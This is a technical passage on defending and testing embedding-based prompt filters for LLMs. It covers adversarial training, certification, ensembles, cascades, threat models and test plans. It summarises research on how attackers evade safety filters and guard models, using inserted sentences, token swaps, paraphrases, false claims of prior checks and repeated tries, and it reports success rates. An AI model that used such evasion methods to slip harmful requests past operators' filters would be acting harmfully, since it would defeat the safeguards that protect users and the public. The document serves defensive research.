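| Shifted token vectors | 80 | 17 | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Inserted content | 64 | 16 | 10.2% | 57.0 |
| Paraphrases | 62 | 16 | 29.6% | 57.3 |
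| All except paraphrases | 163 | 24 | 10.4% | 57.7 |

Training on token swaps hardly changed the retriever's response to inserted sentences, and training on inserted content did nothing against token swaps, probably because the two changes have little in common. A swap keeps the length and most of the wording, and often produces an odd token that the model can learn to discount. An inserted sentence is fluent and adds its own meaning to the average. If A(x) contains only swaps, text with an inserted sentence lies outside it.

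Training on inserted content worked far better for the reranker, which reads the query and passage together, than for the retriever. The share of inserted sentences that raised the reranker's score fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, compared with 10.2% for the retriever. The retriever computes a passage's embedding without the query, so it can't identify which sentence is irrelevant. An embedding filter also compresses the whole prompt into one vector, so its results would probably be closer to the retriever's.

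The combined training had little effect on ordinary accuracy, raising it by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker, and lowering it by 0.4 for the reward model, which scores an LLM's answers. Its gain in robustness was limited. With up to 512 steps allowed, optimised swaps eventually succeeded against every version of the retriever, including the one with combined training. Tamber and colleagues chose this large budget because a smaller one makes every defence look more robust than it is.

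The weak result for paraphrases is compatible with the earlier finding that paraphrase training makes guard models more consistent. That study measured ordinary rewording, while this one measured edits chosen to do damage, and a model can become more consistent under ordinary rewording without resisting those edits.

For a filter, the penalty would have to apply to falls in the score instead of rises, because the attacker wants a malicious prompt to score lower. The developer would penalise s(x) − s(x′) whenever it is positive. With this training, the operator also cannot use an off-the-shelf embedding model unchanged, and has to recompute every stored vector and threshold.

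A version that needs less computation would leave the embedding model unchanged and add altered prompts to the classifier's training data. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all of BERT on data that included altered copies of each training text. This made BERT more robust, but the gains levelled off at around three or four copies. A classifier on a fixed embedding should reach its limit sooner, because it can't recover a distinction that the embedding has lost.

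### Removing a direction within each text

Wang and colleagues propose a different change to the network, called PURE, that needs no altered training texts. It also removes a dominant direction, but it computes that direction afresh for every text, from the vectors of the text's own tokens, before pooling. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the token vectors from the last layer. PURE finds the unit vector v₁ along which these rows have the largest total squared length, and removes it:

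X′ = X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

It then mixes the remaining token vectors in an attention step with no trainable parameters and averages them. The developer fine-tunes the whole network with these steps in place.

The fine-tuning is essential because, in an embedding model that hasn't been retrained, removing v₁ could delete most of the pooled vector. The token vectors of a text tend to point in similar directions, and the formula doesn't subtract their average first, so v₁ usually lies close to that average. For example, if a text has two token vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the squared values sum to 1.28 along the first coordinate and 0.72 along the second, so v₁ is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), whose average is zero.

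Wang and colleagues tested PURE with three automated methods that search for damaging changes to words or characters. On a set of film reviews, BERT's accuracy under the strongest of them rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The best of nine other defences reached 18.1%. The searches queried the defended model, which is a harder test than replaying changes that had worked on the undefended one. On customer reviews the gain was larger, from 4.0% to 37.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

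The method helped less with Qwen2.5, a newer model designed to generate text. Removing one direction raised its accuracy under the same search from 5.7% to 9.1% but did not improve it under the other two. Removing three directions raised it to 13.2%. Removing five raised it hardly any further and lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Many recent embedding models start from models like Qwen, so the method may help them less than it helped BERT. Wang and colleagues did not test inserted sentences or prompt filters.

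They suggest that PURE works because it spreads the embeddings more evenly. This is uncertain because the experiments also change the network's architecture and fine-tuning. The retriever experiment described earlier gives another reason to doubt that evenness alone explains the result, since a far lower average cosine similarity brought no consistent gain in robustness.

### Certified robustness to word substitution

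The defences described so far make a damaging change harder to find, but none of them rules one out. A certificate is a proof that no change in a defined set can alter the classifier's verdict on a given text.

Bouri and Saoud build their certificate on a growth bound matrix M. Its entry M_ij is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input number j, anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If a change moves the inputs by δ, the mean value theorem then gives

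|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ|

If the right-hand side is smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold, the verdict can't change.

For a logistic regression, the slopes are the weights. The earlier worked example had weights (0, 4, −4), so M is (0, 4, 4). If no coordinate of the embedding moves by more than 0.04, the score moves by at most 0.32. The prompt in that example scored 0.33 above the boundary, so the filter would still block it. It is harder to show which changes of wording keep the embedding that close, because that requires a bound for the entire embedding model. Bouri and Saoud derive M for convolutional networks and two kinds of network that read a text in sequence, but not for transformers.

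The permitted changes come from a list of synonyms. Each word can be replaced by any of up to eight words whose vectors lie within a fixed distance of its own. The network takes fixed word vectors as input, so replacing one word changes only that word's inputs, by a known amount. If a text scores 1.5 above the boundary and each replacement can move the score by at most 0.2, the certificate covers any seven replacements but not eight.

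This calculation fails when an attacker can rewrite the prompt freely. Inserting or deleting a word, as a full paraphrase may do, shifts all the later words to new positions, so δ becomes large at almost every input and the bound exceeds any realistic margin. Bouri and Saoud limit their claim to replacements that keep the length fixed, and they note that real attackers don't have to stick to a defender's list of synonyms. A certificate also shows only that synonyms won't change the verdict, not that the verdict is correct, so it is no use if the filter already passes a malicious prompt.

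Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the entries of M to the training loss, which pushes the network towards smaller slopes. On film reviews, a sequence-reading network trained this way kept 76.8% accuracy under one attack that searches for damaging synonyms and 84.3% under another. Without the penalty, it kept less than 1%. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.6%, slightly higher than with standard training. An older method that also certifies robustness to synonym changes was only 77.6% accurate on unaltered reviews and took more than eleven times as long to train.

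However, Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", which their results don't support. The figure is the accuracy that remained after one particular search for replacements that work. A certified figure would be the share of texts for which the bound proves that no permitted replacement works, and it would normally be lower.

A follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bounds the curvature, which is how fast the slopes themselves change. With T_ijk as the bound on curvature, the guarantee becomes

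|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ T_ijk |δⱼ| |δₖ|

For the same M, this bound is looser than the old one, although Bouri and colleagues call it tighter. M is already at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, so the extra curvature term can only widen the bound. With M = 2, a curvature bound of 1 and a shift of 0.1, the old formula gives 0.2 and the new one gives 0.205. A curvature term would help if the first term used the slope at the original text, which can be much smaller than the steepest slope. Penalising curvature in training might still make a network more robust in practice.

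The reported gain in practice comes mostly from measuring accuracy over a different set of texts. For a convolutional network that sorts questions into ten topics, the follow-up reports 90.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 67.3% for the older method. But the 90.7% covers only the texts that the network classified correctly without an attack, which were 63.3% of the total, so its accuracy under attack over all texts is about 57%. The older method's 67.3% appears to be a share of all texts already, so the older method did better under attack. Its accuracy without an attack was also higher, at 72.8%. The same conversion reverses all twelve of the paper's comparisons between the two methods, although some differences are small.

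### Ensembles of small networks

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers. Suppose each of k classifiers makes random errors of variance σ² in its score, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging three classifiers cuts the error variance to a third of a single classifier's if their errors are independent, but only to 87% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Three classifiers that read the same embedding will often fail together.

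*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of the same name that averages the outputs of three small networks, which read the tokens in sequence instead of using a text embedding. One rarely blocks harmless prompts, another catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and the third was trained to distinguish 15 classes of prompt. Together they have 47 million parameters and take about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

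GuardNet had an F1 of 0.92 on a test of 50 prompts that Neves and colleagues generated with a language model. They disclose that the test partly overlaps with publicly known attacks. They also used it to guide the design, trying several networks and ensembles on it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increases F1 on the same prompts from 0.77 to 0.92.

The more useful test used 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. GuardNet's AUC was 0.747, compared with 0.650 for its most cautious member alone, which suggests that the ensemble helped. At the threshold that suited this set best, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts and blocked 53% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.714, compared with 0.667 for a filter that blocks everything.

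Neves and colleagues conclude that varied training data and a well-chosen threshold matter more than model size. Their own comparison is less favourable to small networks, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters caught 91% of the same harmful prompts and blocked only 8% of the harmless ones. GuardNet was about 400 times as fast, however. They also argue that a classifier that generates no text is less exposed to injected instructions. Although such a classifier can't obey an instruction, it can still misclassify one, and they report no test in which anyone chose prompts to defeat GuardNet.

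### Updating the reference set

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a filter improves when its operator adds newly observed attacks to the stored examples. The paper's filter, LADE, represents a prompt by the probabilities that the protected LLM gives to 500 selected tokens as the first token of its answer, rather than by a text embedding. It blocks the prompt if the average distance to the five nearest stored harmful prompts is below a threshold. Adding new attacks would work the same way with embeddings.

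Lee and colleagues collected jailbreaks that one automated method had produced and LADE had missed, and stored them as additional references. Detection of other jailbreaks from that method rose from 42.0% to 93.5%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 2.22% to 5.42%. Each stored example adds a region in which the filter blocks every prompt, including harmless ones.

In traffic with 100 attacks among 100,000 prompts, the update would add about 3,200 false alarms. Even if every attack came from the method in question, it would catch only 51 or 52 more of them, which is about 62 false alarms for each additional attack caught. An operator can reduce the false alarms by giving the new examples a stricter distance threshold, or by removing those that mostly match harmless traffic.

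Lee and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows every part of the defence and optimises against it. LADE's detection rate on 50 harmful prompts fell from 100% to 48%. The rate for the guard model WildGuard fell from 99.7% to 22%, and the rates for three guard models from Meta fell to 2% or less. Under a stronger version of the attack, LADE detected 24% of the prompts without the update and 48% with it, so stored examples helped even against an attacker who had adjusted to them.

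The researchers acknowledge that this test covers one attack method under controlled conditions, doesn't establish robustness to other adaptive attacks, and doesn't guarantee that the update would help against unseen ones. They think LADE held up better than the guard models because it reads the protected LLM's own output, so the attacker has to change that output and still get a harmful answer from the same LLM. With a separate classifier, the attacker can work on evading detection and getting a harmful answer more independently. If this is right, an embedding filter shares the guard models' weakness, since its embedding model is separate from the LLM.

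### Two filters in a row

Operators can also combine a filter with others and block a prompt if any of them flags it. How much this helps depends on whether the filters miss the same attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, for two filters with miss rate m and a correlation φ between their misses,

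share missed by both = m² + φ · m(1 − m)

Each added filter increases the total number of false alarms, unless it blocks only harmless prompts that the other filters already block. The table assumes that each filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, and that false alarms are as correlated between filters as misses are.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks missed by both | Harmless prompts blocked by either |
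|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

With 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts, one such filter catches 80 attacks and blocks 999 harmless prompts, so 7.4% of its blocks are justified. If either of two independent filters can block a prompt, they catch 96 attacks and block 1,988 harmless prompts, which lowers that share to 4.6%. Lowering the first filter's threshold until it also blocks 1.99% of harmless prompts would catch more attacks too, so the pair should be compared with the single filter at that lower threshold. If both filters must flag a prompt to block it, they catch only 64 attacks but block only about 10 harmless prompts, and 86% of their blocks are justified.

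Real filters fall between the extremes. Two classifiers on the same embedding are probably near the bottom of the table. Classifiers on different embedding models should do better, but the inserted words that weakened filters in the study by Liang and colleagues transferred to some extent between models. A word-count classifier or a probe of the LLM's internal state uses different information, and word counts did far better than the embedding filter on one set of injections described earlier. An operator has to count the attacks that both filters miss to find the real figure for a pair, because the separate miss rates don't determine it.

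An attacker can also try prompts until one passes both filters, so the 4% applies only to attacks that were not chosen this way.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

Instead of running every filter on every prompt, an operator can let the embedding filter decide the clear cases and send the rest to a slower, more accurate model. The filter passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and forwards those in between. If it takes t₁ per prompt, the larger model takes t₂, and a share q of the prompts goes forward, then

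average time = t₁ + q · t₂

Using the earlier timings of 37 milliseconds for an embedding filter and 255 for Llama Guard 2, checking a prompt would take about 63 milliseconds on average if the embedding filter forwarded 10% of prompts to Llama Guard 2.

The saving depends on how well the small filter's scores separate the clear cases. Neves and colleagues did not test GuardNet with a larger model, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If GuardNet, at the threshold above, sent every prompt it flagged to Llama 3.1, and the two made independent errors, the pair would wrongly block about 4% of harmless prompts, half as many as Llama alone. It would catch 77% of harmful prompts, compared with 91% for Llama alone. Llama would still have to read the 53% of harmless prompts that GuardNet flagged.

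Accuracy depends on whether the small filter's misses fall within its uncertain range, because the larger model can correct only the prompts it receives. The filter may be confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks. The word-count classifiers described earlier confidently passed 72% of the attacks in new collections, and widening the uncertain range a little would not have caught those. Inserted tokens could also push a malicious prompt's score well below the lower threshold.

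An operator can look for such misses by also forwarding a random sample of the prompts that the filter passes. A 1% sample adds less than 3 milliseconds to the average time, but it finds rare attacks slowly. If 81 attacks in 100,000 prompts got past the filter, as in the earlier example, the sample would contain fewer than one of them on average.

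## How should the robustness of a filter be tested?

A robustness test measures how well a filter works against someone trying to get past it. The result depends on the threat model, which is the tester's assumptions about what this adversary knows about the filter, what they may change, and how many tries they get.

### The threat model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes adversaries who see only a system's decisions, those who also see its scores, and those with full knowledge of it. Adding adversaries who know nothing about the system gives four levels of knowledge.

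| What the adversary has | What this means for an embedding filter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The attacks come from existing collections, and nobody wrote them with this filter in mind |
| Decisions | The adversary can submit prompts and see which ones get through |
| Scores | The adversary also sees a number such as p, and so learns whether a change helped |
| The whole model | The adversary has the embedding model, the classifier's weights and the threshold |

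Most of the accuracy figures above, including the leave-one-dataset-out results, assume an adversary who knows nothing about the filter. But many real filters combine a public embedding model with a private classifier, which gives the adversary partial knowledge. NIST calls such cases gray-box. NVIDIA's documentation, for example, names both the embedding model and the type of classifier. An operator who uses a public embedding model should assume that the adversary has a copy of it.

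In an adaptive test, the tester uses knowledge of the filter to choose inputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defences this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

The threat model must also specify which text the adversary controls. A user writes the whole prompt, but someone who plants an indirect injection controls only one web page or email inside it. The tester should decide whether the adversary may add, reword or translate text, and up to what length. NIST lists control of training data as a separate capability. This capability matters for any filter that adds examples from live traffic to its stored attacks, because an adversary can then influence what the filter learns.

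The number of tries can matter more than anything else. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An embedding filter normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt gains nothing. But the LLM behind it usually picks its words partly at random, so an attacker can resend a prompt that passes the filter until the LLM gives a harmful answer, unless the operator limits repeats. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. They also gave Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, their LLM evaluator counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful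 answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

### Passing the filter is not enough

An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the filter passes the prompt and the LLM then does what the attacker wanted:

P(success) = P(filter passes the prompt) × P(LLM gives a harmful answer, given that the prompt passed)

If the operator also filters the LLM's answers, an attack succeeds only if the harmful answer gets past that filter too. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this stricter definition of success.

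*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for several guard models placed in front of Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages over six attack methods.

| Input filter | Attacks that pass the filter | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard | 70% | 9.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 41% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 39% | 6.3% |

A test should count the attacks that both pass the filter and succeed against the LLM, because the share of attacks that a filter blocks or lets through can be misleading. Llama Guard let through 70% of the attacks, more than seven times the share that succeeded. It blocked the other 30%, but this prevented less than one success per hundred attacks, so the LLM would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. Prompt Guard and WildGuard let through nearly the same share of attacks, but more than twice as many succeeded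 with WildGuard as with Prompt Guard.

The same distinction applies when somebody alters a prompt to lower a filter's score. The alteration may also make the request harder for the LLM to understand, or change the request itself. Xin and colleagues found that some methods evaded filters but made the attacks weaker. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which compares the same requests with and without a jailbreak, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average. According to the benchmark's documentation, a small rise may mean that the model failed to interpret the altered prompt. A drop in a filter's score, or even in its AUC, can therefore overstate the danger unless someone also checks the LLM's answers.

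The result of that check holds only for the LLM that the tester used. In Xin and colleagues' tests without filters, one attack method succeeded on 6% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 98% with Mistral 7B. An operator who switches LLMs should repeat the end-to-end test even if the filter stays the same.

A test also needs a definition of a harmful answer. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an LLM judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 answers they inspected from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used evaluators and notes that they use different definitions of success.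 A test report should state its definition, and the tester should read a sample of the answers.

### Public prompts and new ones

A filter can do well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the same prompts or close copies, a problem known as contamination. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it handles new prompts.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but says the study can't prove it.

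Part of the problem is that about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A model that passes nearly everything will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts the model caught in each set. The ranges below allow for any number of correct verdicts on the ten new harmless prompts.

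| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop came only from the change in the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, and its detection rate fell by more than 50 points.

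This could still be ordinary distribution shift rather than contamination, because many of the new prompts hide a harmful aim behind a business or research purpose, while many public ones state it openly. When writing the new prompts, Young had in mind attack styles that seemed likely to work. Some of the labels are also debatable. The examples that a guard model was supposed to block include a plea for a refund after the deadline and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and a model that passes these may be right. With 145 prompts, the accuracy figures are uncertain by about 8 points either way.

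In a more extreme case with a similar weakness, Neves and colleagues report that a detector from ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. They call this evidence of memorisation, but the detector is designed to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench consists of plainly worded requests. It may have passed the harmful ones because they contain no injection.

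A cleaner test for contamination would use new prompts that match the public ones in style, subject and share of harmless prompts. All of this evidence concerns guard models. Contamination should be easier to rule out for an embedding filter, because the operator usually knows which prompts trained the classifier and can check them for overlap with the benchmark. The embedding model may have seen the benchmark's text during its own training, but probably not the labels.

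### The same attacks on eight systems

Separate studies use different prompts, thresholds and definitions of success, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) held these fixed in an October 2026 comparison of eight systems, none of which was an embedding filter. Five were LLM judges (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM), which are general-purpose models prompted to grade an input. Two were guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The last was Jev, a commercial model that generates no text and returns probabilities for a preset list of questions.

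Li and colleagues gave every system the same attack text and used one set of rules to turn the outputs into decisions. They tested four tasks, including general moderation of harmful requests and detection of phishing emails, with 100 cases per condition and fifty kinds of alteration. They counted an attack as successful only if the system had flagged the original and passed the altered version. Without this rule, the count would include cases that the system missed even before the text was altered.

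Testers learned almost nothing about moderation from the simplest alterations, such as telling the system to ignore its task or claiming a respectable purpose. None got more than 6% of the flagged requests past any of the six systems in that test. GPT-6 Astra had flagged 79 requests, so 6% is about five of them, and Jev's highest rate of 1% is about one. A difference of four requests is too small to rank two systems.

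Some of those flips may not come from the attack. When Li and colleagues resent unaltered moderation inputs, GPT-6 Astra's decision changed 7.5% of the time and Jev's 1.0%. These figures count changes in either direction and include harmless requests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 6%, but they show that a result of that size is weak evidence that an attack works on an LLM judge. An embedding filter that gives identical inputs identical scores avoids this problem, because every change of verdict comes from the alteration.

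The systems did differ under a stronger alteration, which added one sentence narrowing the request to something milder. It got 56% of the flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% to 28% past the GLM models and 9% past Jev. Li and colleagues point out that passing such a message isn't necessarily a mistake, because a mild answer may do little harm. They did not check how an LLM would have replied.

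The order changed on phishing emails. False claims that the content had already passed a check never worked against Jev in moderation, but they made it miss up to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same text made GPT-6 Astra miss 33% and the GLM models only 8% to 11%. The largest effect was on Llama Guard 3. Adding a single sentence about the email's purpose made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. A similar sentence made Prompt Guard 2 flag more injections.

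Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the type of task, since moderation has a clear rule to check, while phishing detection requires weighing the sender, the links and the tone together. This is plausible, but it rests on only one task that requires such weighing. Differences in strictness may also explain part of the reversal. In moderation, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests and the LLM judges 9% to 17%, so Jev's scores for harmful requests may have been further above the threshold. On phishing, none of these systems flagged more than 1% of harmless emails, and Jev lost its lead. A comparison at equal false positive rates could separate the two explanations.

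To test whether hiding a filter's scores helps, researchers ran an automated search limited to eight queries per request. Against Jev, the search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests when it received probabilities and on 4 of 50 when it received only decisions. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 with probabilities and 14 with only decisions. Fifty requests are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but an operator shouldn't count on hiding scores as a defence.

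### A test plan for operators

Testers should set the threshold before any attack, using data that is not part of the test. If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, but if it blocks 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. Tied scores can also push the false positive rate above its target. Li and colleagues set Prompt Guard 2's threshold to flag 1% of clean inputs, but it flagged 4% to 5% because many inputs had exactly the same score. A random forest of 100 trees that counts votes has only 101 possible scores, so it can have the same problem.

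The test should then report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate, and the false positive rate that the frozen threshold produced on the test data. Xin and colleagues show why both are necessary. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried, and they name Prompt Guard as one of the effective filters, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in their study. OpenAI's o3 is better evidence for their conclusion, since it let through less than 10% of the attacks from each method and flagged 14% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were a hard test because they covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

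The tester should take prompts from sources that were left entirely out of the classifier's training data. For an embedding filter, the tester should also measure ‖μ‖ on the service's own harmless traffic and check the vocabulary for tokens that shift embeddings unusually far. These two checks help the tester decide which alterations to test, but they don't show whether the filter is safe.

Testers should check that each prompt was actually altered as intended before counting its result. In Li and colleagues' first run of a translation test, the translating model silently refused 43% of the requests. This produced a large gap between Jev and the LLM judges, which disappeared once all the translations were complete. Testers should also compare each altered prompt with its original and give both the same number of tries. Otherwise, the effect of the alteration can't be separated from the effect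 of trying more often.

Next, people who know the embedding model, the classifier and any correction should run adaptive tests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success changes with the number of tries, instead of reporting it for a single number of tries. Testers should send whatever passes the filter to the actual LLM, and report both the share of attacks that pass the filter and the share that succeed against the LLM. It is best to leave the most effective inputs out of the public report. Young, for instance, withheld the detailed templates.

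All of this has to happen again after every correction, with a new threshold and with new inputs chosen against the corrected filter. Old inputs are still useful for checking that nothing got worse. Suppose a correction makes a filter catch 24 attacks that it used to miss, out of 200, and miss 10 that it used to catch. Detection rises from 60% to 67%. If b is the number of newly caught attacks, c the number of newly missed ones and n the total, then

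standard error of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 13 points. If the tester had used different sets of 200 attacks before and after the correction, the interval would run from −2 to 16 points, and the tester could not rule out that the correction had no effect.

Confidence intervals matter most when the result looks perfect. Suppose a filter misses none of 100 attacks. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this happening would be (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

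m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A miss rate of about 3% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. If a filter misses none of n attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that it misses fewer than one attack in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss. The bootstrap, a common method for estimating uncertainty, fails here because it draws new samples from the observed results, and if those are all zeros, every new sample is too. This is why Li and colleagues give an interval from 0 to 0 for several attacks on Jev. With 79 flagged requests, the upper limit should be nearly 4%.

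A 3% miss rate can be serious, because an adversary with 50 independent tries would have a 78% chance of getting past the filter at least once. The 3% limit also assumes that the 100 attacks are independent draws from the attacks the filter will face. A hundred variants of one template are closer to a single trial, and an adversary who studies the filter won't choose attacks at random.
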